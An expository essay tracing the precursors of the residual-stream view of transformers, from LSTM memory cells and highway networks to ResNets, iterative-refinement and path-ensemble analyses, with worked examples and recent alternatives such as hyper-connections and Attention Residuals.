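# Precursors of the residual-stream view of transformers

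## What the residual-stream view says

The residual-stream view is a way of describing the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each piece of text in its input. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. Each vector is a running total of what the layers so far have contributed, and it is the only route by which one layer can affect another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The paper came out of the AI company Anthropic, and its aim was to reverse-engineer language models by working out from a model's trained weights what it computes, as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability,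 the field that pursues this aim, still use the description. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduce the transformer in almost the same terms in their November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

### From tokens to logits

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed the transformer for translation, with one stack of layers to process the source sentence and a second to produce the target sentence. GPT-style language models keep only the second stack, the decoder. Given the text so far, a decoder-only transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token.

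The text enters as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The small models in the 2021 framework paper had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, which is a vector of learned numbers. This vector stays the same length throughout the network. Vaswani and colleagues used 512 numbers. In OpenAI's GPT-3, the length ranges from 768 in the smallest version to 12,288 in the largest, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). To represent word order, Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to each embedding, while the models of Elhage and colleagues add position information inside the attention layers.

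Above the embedding sits a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. (People often call a whole block a layer, which is how the largest GPT-3 comes to have "96 layers".)

Information moves between tokens only in the attention layer, which has several heads running in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. To score how much one token draws on another, the head takes the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key, then divides it by the square root of their dimension. It sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity so that no information flows from later text to earlier. The softmax function then turns each token's scores into nonnegative weights that add up to one, with zero weight on later tokens. The matrix of these weights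 is the head's attention pattern. The head uses the weights to average the value vectors, and a fourth matrix turns the average back into a vector of full length.

The feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. One matrix expands the vector, from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original design. A nonlinear function then acts on each number individually; Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A second matrix reduces the result to 512 numbers. The intermediate numbers are the layer's hidden units, or neurons.

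Both kinds of layer have a residual connection, meaning the network adds the layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. Both also have layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. This is meant to keep the numbers in a range where training is stable.

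After the last block, the model normalizes the final token's vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. The result is the logits, one score for each item in the vocabulary, which a softmax turns into probabilities.

### The state as a sum

The residual-stream view consists of four claims about transformers. A token's vector at any depth is the sum of its embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Layers communicate by reading from and writing to that sum linearly. They can use separate subspaces to do this, which makes the vector's dimensions a kind of bandwidth. An implicit set of weights connects any two layers.

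The sum takes two lines to derive. Number the layers from 1 upwards, counting attention and feed-forward layers alike. Let x₀ stand for the embedding and Fₖ for whatever layer k computes. The residual connection gives

xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + Fₖ(xₖ₋₁),

and substituting this rule into itself all the way down gives

xₙ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₁) + … + Fₙ(xₙ₋₁).

The state after layer n is the embedding plus the output of every layer up to that point. This state is called the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that the term fits because each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it. Elhage and colleagues preferred it to the older practice of also calling these vectors embeddings, partly because they believed that the vector at one token often carries information about other tokens.

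The sum has a separate term for each layer, but the layers are not independent, because F₂ takes x₁ as its input and x₁ already contains the output of layer 1. The formula shows exactly what each layer added but doesn't explain why.

Whether the state is exactly a sum of layer outputs depends on where the network normalizes. Vaswani and colleagues normalized after each addition, so every layer rescaled the whole running total, and the state was not a plain sum. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls this arrangement Post-LN and notes that BERT, Google's 2018 language model, also uses it. The alternative, Pre-LN, normalizes only the copy that goes into a layer and leaves the total unchanged. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), modern transformers have dropped Post-LN and Pre-LN is now prevalent, though its running total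 can grow exponentially with depth. The residual-stream view therefore fits GPT-3 and most of its descendants much better than it fits the 2017 transformer.

The view also fits some of the newest models less well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that carry several parallel streams for each token. At every layer, a small matrix whose entries depend on the input mixes these streams before the layer's output is added. Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, goes further. Its developer, Kimi (2026), announced that it retrieves earlier representations selectively "rather than accumulating them uniformly". *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for this technique, called Attention Residuals. The input to each layer is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs, with weights that come from a softmax. In an ordinary transformer, each of those terms has a weight of exactly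 one. In both newer designs, a layer's input is still a combination of earlier outputs, but the coefficients vary with the input and must be computed to determine what a layer contributed.

### Linear reads and writes

In the terms of the 2021 framework paper, a layer reads from the stream when it multiplies the state by a learned matrix. It writes when it multiplies an internal result by another learned matrix and adds the product to the state. A feed-forward layer reads with its first matrix and writes with its second. An attention head reads with its query, key and value matrices and writes with its output matrix. The nonlinear steps, the softmax and the ReLU, happen inside the layers, between a read and a write. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a communication channel because it computes nothing itself.

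Vaswani and colleagues describe an attention layer as joining the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplying that vector by one large output matrix. The same output can be computed by splitting the matrix into blocks, one per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products. Computers run the first version faster, but the second lets one treat each head as separately adding its own output to the residual stream.

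Normalization is again the awkward part, since a Pre-LN layer reads a normalized copy of the state and dividing by a standard deviation is not linear. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map and that the learned scale and shift are also fixed, so one can fold all of these into the weights of the read that follows. Only the division remains. It multiplies everything the layer reads at that token by a single number, so it preserves the proportions among the earlier contributions. They concede that this number differs from layer to layer and from token to token, which makes quantities that have passed through different layers hard to compare. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) credit Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) with observing that layer normalization is affine (linear plus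 a constant) once one holds the standard deviation fixed.

If all access to the stream is linear, its individual coordinates have no special status. Suppose we rotate every state by a matrix R, putting R in front of every matrix that writes to the stream and the inverse of R behind every matrix that reads from it. Each read then undoes the rotation, so every layer receives the same numbers as before and the model's predictions do not change. Elhage and colleagues call this having no privileged basis. It is therefore probably a mistake to ask what the 300th number of the state means. The hidden units of a feed-forward layer are different, because the ReLU acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change the result.

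### Subspaces and bandwidth

A head in the largest GPT-3 works with vectors of 128 numbers, so it writes to a subspace of at most 128 dimensions, about one per cent of the stream's 12,288. Two heads can write to subspaces that do not overlap, and a later head whose read matrix picks out only one of these receives nothing from the other. *The Transformer Cookbook* compares a transformer that works this way to a straight-line program, one without loops or branches, in which each layer sets some variables once and all later layers can read them.

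What a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues therefore think of the stream's dimensions as memory or bandwidth, which they expect to be scarce. A feed-forward layer typically has four hidden units for every dimension of the stream. In their example of a transformer with 50 blocks, the first 25 feed-forward layers together have 100 times as many hidden units as the stream has dimensions, and the remaining layers have about as many. The earlier layers can pass information to the later ones only through the stream.

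The hundred-to-one ratio is based on a count of units. The actual load on the stream could be far lower, because hidden units are often inactive and many may carry overlapping information. The direct evidence is weaker than the arithmetic. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the models' embeddings and unembeddings. In models with a wide stream, both were concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which would leave most of the stream free for the layers in between. The paper also reports hints that some components clear space in the stream. Certain hidden units have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they write roughly the negative of what they read. Some heads that attend mainly to the current token show a similar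 pattern. The paper acknowledges that such components might delete information only under certain conditions, which would be a more specific function than clearing space.

### Virtual weights

Suppose layer 2 writes with a matrix B₂ and layer 5 reads with a matrix A₅. The part of layer 5's input that comes from layer 2 is then A₅B₂ times whatever layer 2 computed internally. The model doesn't store this product, but for this part of the signal, the two layers behave as if it connected them directly. Elhage and colleagues call A₅B₂ the virtual weights between the layers. If its entries are all near zero, layer 5 picks up almost nothing of what layer 2 wrote. Large entries show which hidden units in layer 2 feed which hidden units in layer 5.

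The largest GPT-3 model has 96 blocks, or 192 layers, which makes 18,336 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, each with its own virtual weights. The bandwidth limit also appears in the matrix product that gives these weights, as a limit on its rank, the number of independent signals it can carry. Between two feed-forward layers that are four times as wide as the stream, the matrix of virtual weights has four times as many rows and columns as the stream has dimensions, but its rank cannot exceed the width of the stream.

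Virtual weights have an advantage over the state as an object of study because they do not depend on the state's arbitrary coordinates. The rotation described above turns A₅ into A₅R⁻¹ and B₂ into RB₂, and the two rotations cancel in the product A₅B₂. Elhage and colleagues give a related reason for preferring virtual weights, which is that they separate the messages between layers, whereas the state carries so many at once that it is hard to interpret whole. Multiplying out all the layers of a model in this way gives path expansion, which becomes difficult wherever a nonlinear step intervenes.

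### An example in two dimensions

An example model has a two-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of three words ("rain", "falls" and "stops") and two feed-forward layers with one hidden unit each. It has no normalization, and its input is the single token "rain".

The embedding of "rain" is (1, 0). Layer 1 reads with the weights (1, 0), gets 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and writes 1 × (0, 2). The state is now (1, 2). Layer 2 reads with the weights (0, ½), gets 0 × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1, and writes 1 × (1, −1). The final state is (1, 0) + (0, 2) + (1, −1) = (2, 1).

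Let the unembedding vectors be (1, −1) for "rain", (1, 1) for "falls" and (0, 2) for "stops". A word's logit is the dot product of its vector with the final state. For "falls" that is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. Because the final state is a sum, one can also take the dot product with each part separately and add up afterwards:

| Part of the final state | "rain" | "falls" | "stops" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
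| Layer 1 (0, 2) | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| Layer 2 (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Final state (2, 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The softmax turns the last row into probabilities of about 9, 67 and 24 per cent, so the model predicts "falls". Ferrando and colleagues write out the same decomposition for a full transformer, with one term for every attention head and every feed-forward layer. The algebra is no harder there. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) write in the course notes *Formulation* that one can "simply move the unembedding matrix" inside the sum.

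In the table, layer 2 adds nothing to the logit of "falls", but the model would not predict "falls" without it. After layer 1, the logits are 3 for "falls" and 4 for "stops", and layer 2 reverses their order by subtracting 2 from "stops". Adding the same number to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. The embedding contributes 1 to the logit of "falls" minus that of "stops", layer 1 contributes −2, and layer 2 contributes 2.

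A row also doesn't show what would happen if one removed the layer, because it records only the layer's direct contribution. Following the indirect contributions requires the virtual weights. The virtual weight from layer 1's hidden unit to layer 2's is (0, ½) · (0, 2) = 1, while the embedding's contribution to layer 2's reading is (0, ½) · (1, 0) = 0, so layer 2 depends entirely on layer 1. Subtracting layer 1's row from the totals would give logits of 3, 1 and −2. But if one deletes layer 1 and runs the model again, layer 2 reads zero and writes nothing, and the logits are 1, 1 and 0.

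RMSNorm is a simplified form of layer normalization that Ferrando and colleagues note is used in Meta's Llama 2. It skips subtracting the mean and divides the state by its root mean square, which here is √(5/2), or about 1.58. Ignoring any learned scale, a final RMSNorm would divide every number in the table by 1.58. The probabilities would move closer together, but "falls" would still have the highest probability, and each part's share of each logit would stay the same.

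### What counts as a precursor

The example uses little beyond the rule that a matrix times a sum equals the sum of the products, and Elhage and colleagues said that most of their mathematical observations were not new. Later papers credit the view differently. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) says that the 2021 framework paper "popularized" it. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) cites three works for the idea of the residual connection as an information stream, the earliest being a 2020 post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. What did the 2021 framework paper build on, recombine, and leave aside?

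Dates alone cannot settle this, because an earlier work can be related to a later one in different ways. It may be a source that the later authors acknowledge, in which case their own text is the evidence. It may contain the same idea, reached separately, which is a real possibility with mathematics this simple because anyone who multiplies out the same product gets the same terms. Or it may contain an idea that was available in 2021 and relevant to the later authors' problem, but that they did not use. Citations help to distinguish these cases but are not always conclusive, because authors sometimes find a related paper only after finishing their own work, and sometimes know a result well but see no reason to mention it.

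## Skip connections from LSTMs to residual networks

In a footnote to the 2021 framework paper, Elhage and colleagues trace the addition central to the residual stream to the LSTM and the highway network, both from Jürgen Schmidhuber's research group, and to the later residual network. The people who built these networks wanted to make them trainable, and researchers only later used the sum to interpret a network.

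### Why gradients vanish

A neural network learns from its gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would change the error. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the error at the output. Each layer multiplies the signal by some factor, so the signal is multiplied by many factors before it reaches a weight far from the output.

Sepp Hochreiter analysed this product in his 1991 diploma thesis for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and feed their previous state back in at each step. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) restate the result in *Long Short-Term Memory*. An error signal that travels back q steps is multiplied by q factors of the form f′ × w, where w is a connection weight and f′ is the slope of a unit's activation function. The logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped function, has a slope of at most 0.25, so with weights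 of 1, ten steps shrink the signal to a millionth of its size or less. Larger weights don't prevent this, because they push units onto the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. A higher learning rate doesn't help either, because it amplifies short-range and long-range signals equally. If the factors exceed 1, the signal grows exponentially instead.

In *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*, Hochreiter compares methods on a task in which a network must remember the first symbol of a sequence until the end. With a delay of 4 steps, one standard algorithm, real-time recurrent learning, succeeded in 22 to 78 per cent of trials, depending on the learning rate. With a delay of 10 steps, it succeeded in none. The LSTM succeeded in every trial with a delay of 100 steps.

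### The LSTM's running total

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber asked what a single unit connected to itself would need in order to pass errors back unchanged. The factor f′ × w must equal exactly 1, which a linear unit with a self-connection of weight 1 achieves. They built their memory cell around such a unit:

s(t) = s(t−1) + i(t) × g(t).

Here s is the content of the cell, g is the candidate new content, and i is an input gate. The gate is a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current input and the network's state. Since s starts at zero, the content at any time is the sum of everything the gate has let in. The residual stream has the same algebra, with layers in place of time steps.

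Additive updates predate the 1997 LSTM paper. In it, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber cite a 1993 method by Sun and colleagues that updates a unit by adding the scaled current input to its old value. They objected that later, irrelevant inputs corrupt what the unit has stored. The LSTM's input gate protects the cell from these inputs, and its output gate controls when the stored content reaches the rest of the network. They described the problem as one of controlling "write operations" and "read operations", vocabulary that Elhage and colleagues later used for layers.

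A total that never resets can also grow without limit. As *Understanding LSTM* (2019) explains, a later version of the cell multiplies s(t−1) by a learned forget gate, which can clear the content when it is no longer useful. The gate starts close to 1, so early in training the cell still behaves like a plain sum.

### From gates to a plain sum

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, carried the idea from time to depth. An ordinary layer replaces its input x with some function H(x). A highway layer computes

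y = T(x) × H(x) + (1 − T(x)) × x,

where T, the transform gate, holds a number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the vector. A closed gate copies the input and an open one gives an ordinary layer. The gates start mostly closed, a trick the paper credits to the work on forget gates.

*Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), a longer version of the paper, compared plain and highway networks of 10, 20, 50 and 100 layers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both kinds of network had about 5,000 parameters per layer. The plain networks did well up to 20 layers and then deteriorated. The 50- and 100-layer highway networks performed about as well as the shallow ones, and at 100 layers the highway network's training loss was less than a hundredth of the plain network's. Inside trained 50-layer highway networks, most entries of the vector stayed constant over many layers, and which gates opened depended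 on the image.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, removed the gates:

y = x + F(x).

In a residual network, or ResNet, F stands for two or three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Its designers, at Microsoft Research, were puzzled that adding layers to a plain network could raise its training error, since the new layers could simply copy their input and leave the network's performance unchanged. On ImageNet, a photo collection with 1,000 classes, a plain network with 34 layers had a higher training error than one with 18. Its validation error was also higher, at 28.54 per cent against 27.94. With residual connections, the 34-layer network had the lower validation error, at 25.03 per cent against 27.88.

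Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause. Their plain networks used batch normalization, which rescales each feature by its mean and spread over a batch of images, and they checked that the gradients had healthy sizes. They suspected that the networks converged extremely slowly, but left the reason open. So although the residual connection resembles the LSTM's solution, its designers were addressing a somewhat different problem. They proposed that if a layer's ideal function is close to copying its input, learning a small correction is easier than learning to copy from scratch. The outputs of F were indeed generally smaller than the responses of plain layers, and smaller still in deeper networks.

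The deepest ImageNet model had 152 layers. An ensemble of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 per cent, the share of images for which the right label was not among its five best guesses. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, a 110-layer network reached 6.43 per cent error. A 1,202-layer network also trained without difficulty but had a higher test error of 7.93 per cent, which He and colleagues attributed to overfitting.

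### Keeping the shortcut clean

The 2015 network still applied a ReLU to each sum, so its state was not quite a running total. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, worked out what happens when nothing touches the state except addition. For any earlier layer k and later layer n,

xₙ = xₖ + Fₖ₊₁(xₖ) + … + Fₙ(xₙ₋₁).

With k = 0 this is the formula for the residual stream, in print the year before the transformer. He and colleagues also drew the contrast with a plain network, whose state is essentially a product of matrices. For the error E, the chain rule then gives

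∂E/∂xₖ = ∂E/∂xₙ × (1 + ∂(Fₖ₊₁ + … + Fₙ)/∂xₖ).

The gradient's constant term of 1 carries the error signal from any later state back to any earlier one without passing through weights. The gradient would vanish only if its other term equaled −1 for every example in a batch, which is unlikely.

Now suppose each layer multiplies the old state by λ before adding to it. The 1 becomes a product of λs. In a 110-layer ResNet, which has 54 residual units, λ = 0.5 would reduce it to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. He and colleagues tried this and other changes to the shortcut in that network, and took the median of five runs on CIFAR-10:

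| Treatment of the old state | Test error |
|---|---|
| Left unchanged | 6.61% |
| Gated, with the gate almost fully open at the start | 6.91% |
| Highway-style gates on both x and F, best setting | 8.70% |
| Passed through a learned linear map (1×1 convolution) | 12.22% |
| Halved, with F halved too | 12.35% |
| Gated, with the gate half open at the start | 12.86% |
| Halved, with F unchanged | above 20% |

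The versions with a gate on the shortcut alone or a learned map could in principle learn to copy the state exactly. They still had higher training errors, so the problem was optimization rather than what the networks could represent.

The original ResNet still applied a ReLU after each addition. Kaiming He and colleagues moved it, along with batch normalization, to the start of F, where both affect only the copy of the state that the layer processes. At 110 layers the error fell only slightly, from 6.61 to 6.37 per cent, but at 1,001 layers it fell from 7.61 to 4.92 per cent. Pre-LN transformers put layer normalization in the same position. Unlike a transformer, an image ResNet changes the size of its state a few times between input and output. The shortcut is not an identity at those points, so the state is an exact sum of an earlier state and the layer outputs only within each stage between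 them.

The case against gates was weaker than it appears from the table. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, pointed out that He and colleagues had computed their gates from a single image position, while the main branch used a wider area. With equally capable gates, 50-layer highway networks had top-5 errors of 7.29 and 7.53 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 7.17 for a ResNet with about as many parameters. In a small language model, gates did clearly better. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 92.6 with plain layers, 91.3 with residual layers and 79.1 with standard highway layers. Greff and colleagues suggest that language modelling sometimes requires replacing a feature entirely, which a gate makes easy. But the model had only two highway layers, or four residual ones, feeding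 into an LSTM, so the result is weak evidence about deep stacks.

### Refining one estimate

Greff and colleagues proposed that all the blocks within a stage of a ResNet estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough guess and the rest improve it, and the level of abstraction changes only between stages. If A is the value towards which a feature is converging and aₖ is its value after block k, then aₖ − A should average zero over the data, so each block's update must also average zero. The usual account of deep learning, in which each layer builds a new, more abstract representation out of the previous one, is hard to reconcile with a trained ResNet's tolerance for losing a layer.

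Greff and colleagues tested this on 5,000 ImageNet images with a trained 50-layer ResNet. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage, the estimates were too low. This is fairly weak support. Batch normalization already encourages updates that average zero, as they note. And if A is taken from the end of a stage, the spread would tend to shrink even for unrelated updates, because fewer of them remain. A set of feature visualizations by Chu and colleagues, which the paper reproduces, is more suggestive. After one block, the nine image patches that most strongly activated a certain filter showed six shiny highlights and three light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine were highlights, so the filter had become more selective while still responding to the same kind of feature.

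Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a sharper meaning. If the updates are small, a first-order Taylor expansion of the loss L gives

L(xₙ) ≈ L(xₖ) + the sum over later blocks of F · ∂L/∂x,

where each gradient is taken at the state that the block receives. Training lowers the left-hand side, so it favours updates that point against the gradient. Each block then does to the state roughly what a step of gradient descent does to the weights.

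Jastrzębski and colleagues found, as predicted, that the cosine between a block's output and the gradient was negative in every block of four kinds of ResNet on CIFAR-10, and more strongly negative in later blocks. In the last block of a 110-layer network it was about −0.1. The state there has 4,096 entries, and the cosine between two random vectors of that length typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so chance doesn't explain the alignment. But most of the update is perpendicular to the gradient.

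In the two networks without convolutions on the shortcut, the first blocks changed the state by up to twice its own length, while later blocks made small adjustments. Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that ResNets build representations in early blocks and refine them in later ones. In networks with convolutions on the shortcuts, those convolutions built much of the representation.

If late blocks repeat one procedure, it should be possible to run the same block again. Experiments showed that late blocks do similar work but are not copies of one another. In one test, researchers applied the last block of a 110-layer network 20 more times, scaling down its output to stop the state from exploding. Accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43 to 53 per cent, though there were only about 51 such images and the overall test loss got worse. Reusing one set of weights for most blocks in a stage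 hurt performance until each use had its own batch normalization. With that fix, a 110-layer network had 6.62 per cent error, against 6.99 for an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many parameters and 6.13 for a 110-layer network with three times as many.

### What a ResNet's stream lacks

Elhage and colleagues observe that a fully linear stream is very unusual, and that even ResNets apply nonlinear functions either to the stream or whenever a layer accesses it. The two designs by He and colleagues illustrate both cases. The 2015 version applies a ReLU to the stream after adding each layer's output, whereas in the 2016 version the sum is left unchanged and each layer applies a ReLU to its own copy before the first matrix.

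The second case matters more here because it has the sum without the rest of the residual-stream view. A ReLU between one layer's write and the next layer's read prevents the two matrices from being multiplied into virtual weights. It also gives individual coordinates a special status that they lack in a transformer's stream. Residual networks therefore had the exact sum in 2016, but their layers did not read from it linearly.

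The same difference limits how well the refinement interpretation applies to transformers. Greff and colleagues follow the i-th feature from block to block, which assumes that coordinate i has its own meaning that persists across blocks. The cosine that Jastrzębski and colleagues measured does not depend on the choice of coordinates, so their version makes sense for transformers too. The logit lens, which decodes predictions at middle layers, later applied a similar idea to language models.

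### Redesigning the sum

Most large language models still carry a single stream (*xHC*, 2026), but there are now alternatives to the plain sum. One criticism of the sum is dilution. Every layer's output is added with the same weight while the total grows, so each layer's share shrinks with depth (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) adds that layer 30 cannot selectively reread what layer 3 wrote, because it receives only the total. It could do so if layers wrote to separate subspaces and the layers in between did not change layer 3's subspace.

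Attention Residuals, the technique in Kimi K3, addresses the complaint by giving each layer its own weighted average of earlier outputs, but storing all those outputs takes a lot of memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that adds outputs in the ordinary way within groups of four transformer blocks and applies the learned weights only to the group totals. A simple implementation of the full method would have tripled the memory used for saved activations during training.

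Hyper-connections keep several streams per token, usually four. If the rows of a matrix X are the streams, a layer updates them by

X ← HX + pᵀF(qX),

where q combines the streams into one input, p distributes the output among them, and H mixes the old streams. Unrolling this rule puts a product of H matrices in front of the early state, which is the problem of the λs again. A variant called mHC therefore constrains H, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) explains that the constraint prevents uncontrolled amplification across streams. Developers of frontier models have adopted mHC, according to *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026), which also reports that a simpler design matched its downstream performance on models with 15 and 30 billion parameters.

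The extra streams may serve as memory. In language models that generate text by filling in masked words over several passes, *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that some streams retained useful early information while others changed. Mixing between streams seems to matter less. *GHC* (2026) describes a version that sets H to the identity matrix, so each stream is again the embedding plus a weighted sum of layer outputs. This version performs about as well as mHC and runs more efficiently, and several recent language models use it.

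## Residual networks as sums of many paths

The plain sum for a residual network of n blocks has n + 1 terms, one for the input and one for each block's output. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) instead divided the network into 2ⁿ paths, each of which enters some blocks and skips the rest. They deleted and rearranged blocks in trained image classifiers to see how much the paths depend on one another, and concluded that the paths behave like an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. The division into paths is exact for gradients and for linear networks but looser for the predictions of a nonlinear network, and most of the later argument concerns that difference.

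### Eight paths through three blocks

In a network with three blocks, x₃ = x₂ + F₃(x₂). Substituting x₂ = x₁ + F₂(x₁) and then x₁ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) gives

x₃ = x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀)) + F₃(x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₂(x₀ + F₁(x₀))).

The input x₀ appears eight times on the right. Each appearance is the start of a path, and the functions wrapped around it are the blocks that the path enters. The last x₀ sits inside F₁, F₂ and F₃, so its path goes through all three blocks, while the first x₀ skips everything. If the blocks are linear, so that each Fᵢ multiplies its input by a matrix Aᵢ, the eight paths become eight separate terms:

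| Blocks entered | Length of path | Term in a linear network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | x₀ |
| 1 | 1 | A₁x₀ |
| 2 | 1 | A₂x₀ |
| 3 | 1 | A₃x₀ |
| 1, 2 | 2 | A₂A₁x₀ |
| 1, 3 | 2 | A₃A₁x₀ |
| 2, 3 | 2 | A₃A₂x₀ |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | A₃A₂A₁x₀ |

These are the terms one gets by multiplying out (1 + A₃)(1 + A₂)(1 + A₁)x₀, where 1 stands for the identity matrix.

A path either goes through or skips each block, so n blocks have 2ⁿ paths. The number of paths that go through exactly k blocks is the binomial coefficient n!/(k!(n − k)!), which for three blocks gives 1, 3, 3 and 1 as k runs from 0 to 3. Most paths therefore go through about n/2 blocks. The 110-layer ResNet has 54 two-layer blocks, and so about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ paths. More than 95 per cent of them go through between 19 and 35 blocks, and only one goes through all 54.

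Deleting block 2 means setting F₂ to zero, which leaves

x₀ + F₁(x₀) + F₃(x₀ + F₁(x₀)).

Now x₀ appears four times. In a network of n blocks, each block lies on exactly half of the 2ⁿ paths, so deleting one block leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ paths. A plain network has only one path from the first layer to the last, and deleting any layer breaks it.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, using the 2016 design that leaves the running total untouched. They then removed one block at a time and tested the network without retraining it. They did the same to a 15-layer version of VGG, a plain convolutional network from 2014, giving every layer 128 channels so that any layer could be removed. Removing any VGG layer raised the error to about 90 per cent, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. In the ResNet, only removing one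 of the few blocks that shrink the image raised the error noticeably, and the increase was modest. A 200-layer ResNet on ImageNet gave similar results, though removing the shrinking blocks had a larger effect.

The error rose smoothly as more random blocks were removed at once. Removing ten of the 54 blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ paths, about a thousandth of the original number (the paper mistakenly gives a millionth). The error was then around 20 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for an intact network of this size. The network still classified most images correctly at that point, but its performance collapsed when 20 blocks were removed.

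To test the effect of reordering blocks, Veit and colleagues swapped random pairs and used a rank correlation to measure how far the new order departed from the old. Error again rose smoothly as the order changed more. Greff and colleagues point out that this result is limited because a block can only be swapped with one that handles data of the same shape, so all the swaps were within stages.

Real ensembles also get worse gradually as they lose members, which is the main reason for comparing residual networks to them. But the number of paths can't explain the results alone. Every block lies on half of the paths, so if only the number of paths mattered, all blocks would matter equally. Jastrzębski and colleagues deleted single blocks from four kinds of ResNet and found that, in two of them, losing the first blocks was catastrophic while losing most later ones had little effect.

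Veit and colleagues reply with an argument about path length, the number of blocks a path passes through. Deleting d of n blocks leaves a fraction C(n − d, k)/C(n, k) of the paths of length k, where C is the binomial coefficient. Deleting one of 54 blocks removes half of all paths but only 9 per cent of those of length five. If short paths contribute most to the network's output, its performance should hardly change. The argument is weaker for ten deletions, which by the same formula leave 34 per cent of the paths of length five but only 8 per cent of those of length eleven.

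### Which paths carry the gradient

For gradients, the expansion into paths is exact however nonlinear the blocks are. The chain rule gives

∂x₃/∂x₀ = (1 + J₃)(1 + J₂)(1 + J₁),

where Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of Fᵢ at the state that the block received. Products of matrices always multiply out, so there are eight terms here and 2ⁿ in general. The term that enters no block is the constant 1 in the formula of He and colleagues.

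Veit and colleagues measured what the other terms contribute. They ran a batch of images forward as usual through a trained network of 54 blocks. They then sent the error signal back through k randomly chosen blocks, bypassing the rest, and recorded the size of the gradient that reached the input, repeating this 1,000 times for each path length k. The size fell roughly exponentially with k. To find the total contribution at each length, they multiplied the average size by the number of paths of that length. Very short paths are rare and long ones carry almost no gradient, so the total peaks in between. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, or 10 to 34 layers, which make up 0.45 per cent of the paths.

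The calculation adds up the sizes of gradients and ignores their directions, so it overstates the contribution of any group of paths whose gradients partly cancel. It also describes a network that has finished training. For a more direct test, Veit and colleagues trained a 54-block network from scratch using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, which centres the path lengths on 11.5. The error was 5.96 per cent, against 6.10 per cent with ordinary training, a difference that was not statistically significant. Stochastic depth, an earlier training method, similarly drops random blocks.

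A ResNet can therefore learn without ever using all of its blocks at once. The experiment is weaker evidence for the range of 5 to 17, because every batch still trained a complete network of 23 blocks. Veit and colleagues concluded that residual connections avoid the vanishing gradient by providing paths short enough that the gradient has little chance to vanish, rather than by preserving a signal through the full depth.

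### What "ensemble" can mean

An ordinary ensemble averages the predictions of its individual models. Veit and colleagues say that residual networks are not strict ensembles. Residual networks differ from ordinary ensembles in at least two ways: their paths share blocks and are trained together, and in a nonlinear network, most paths have no separate output.

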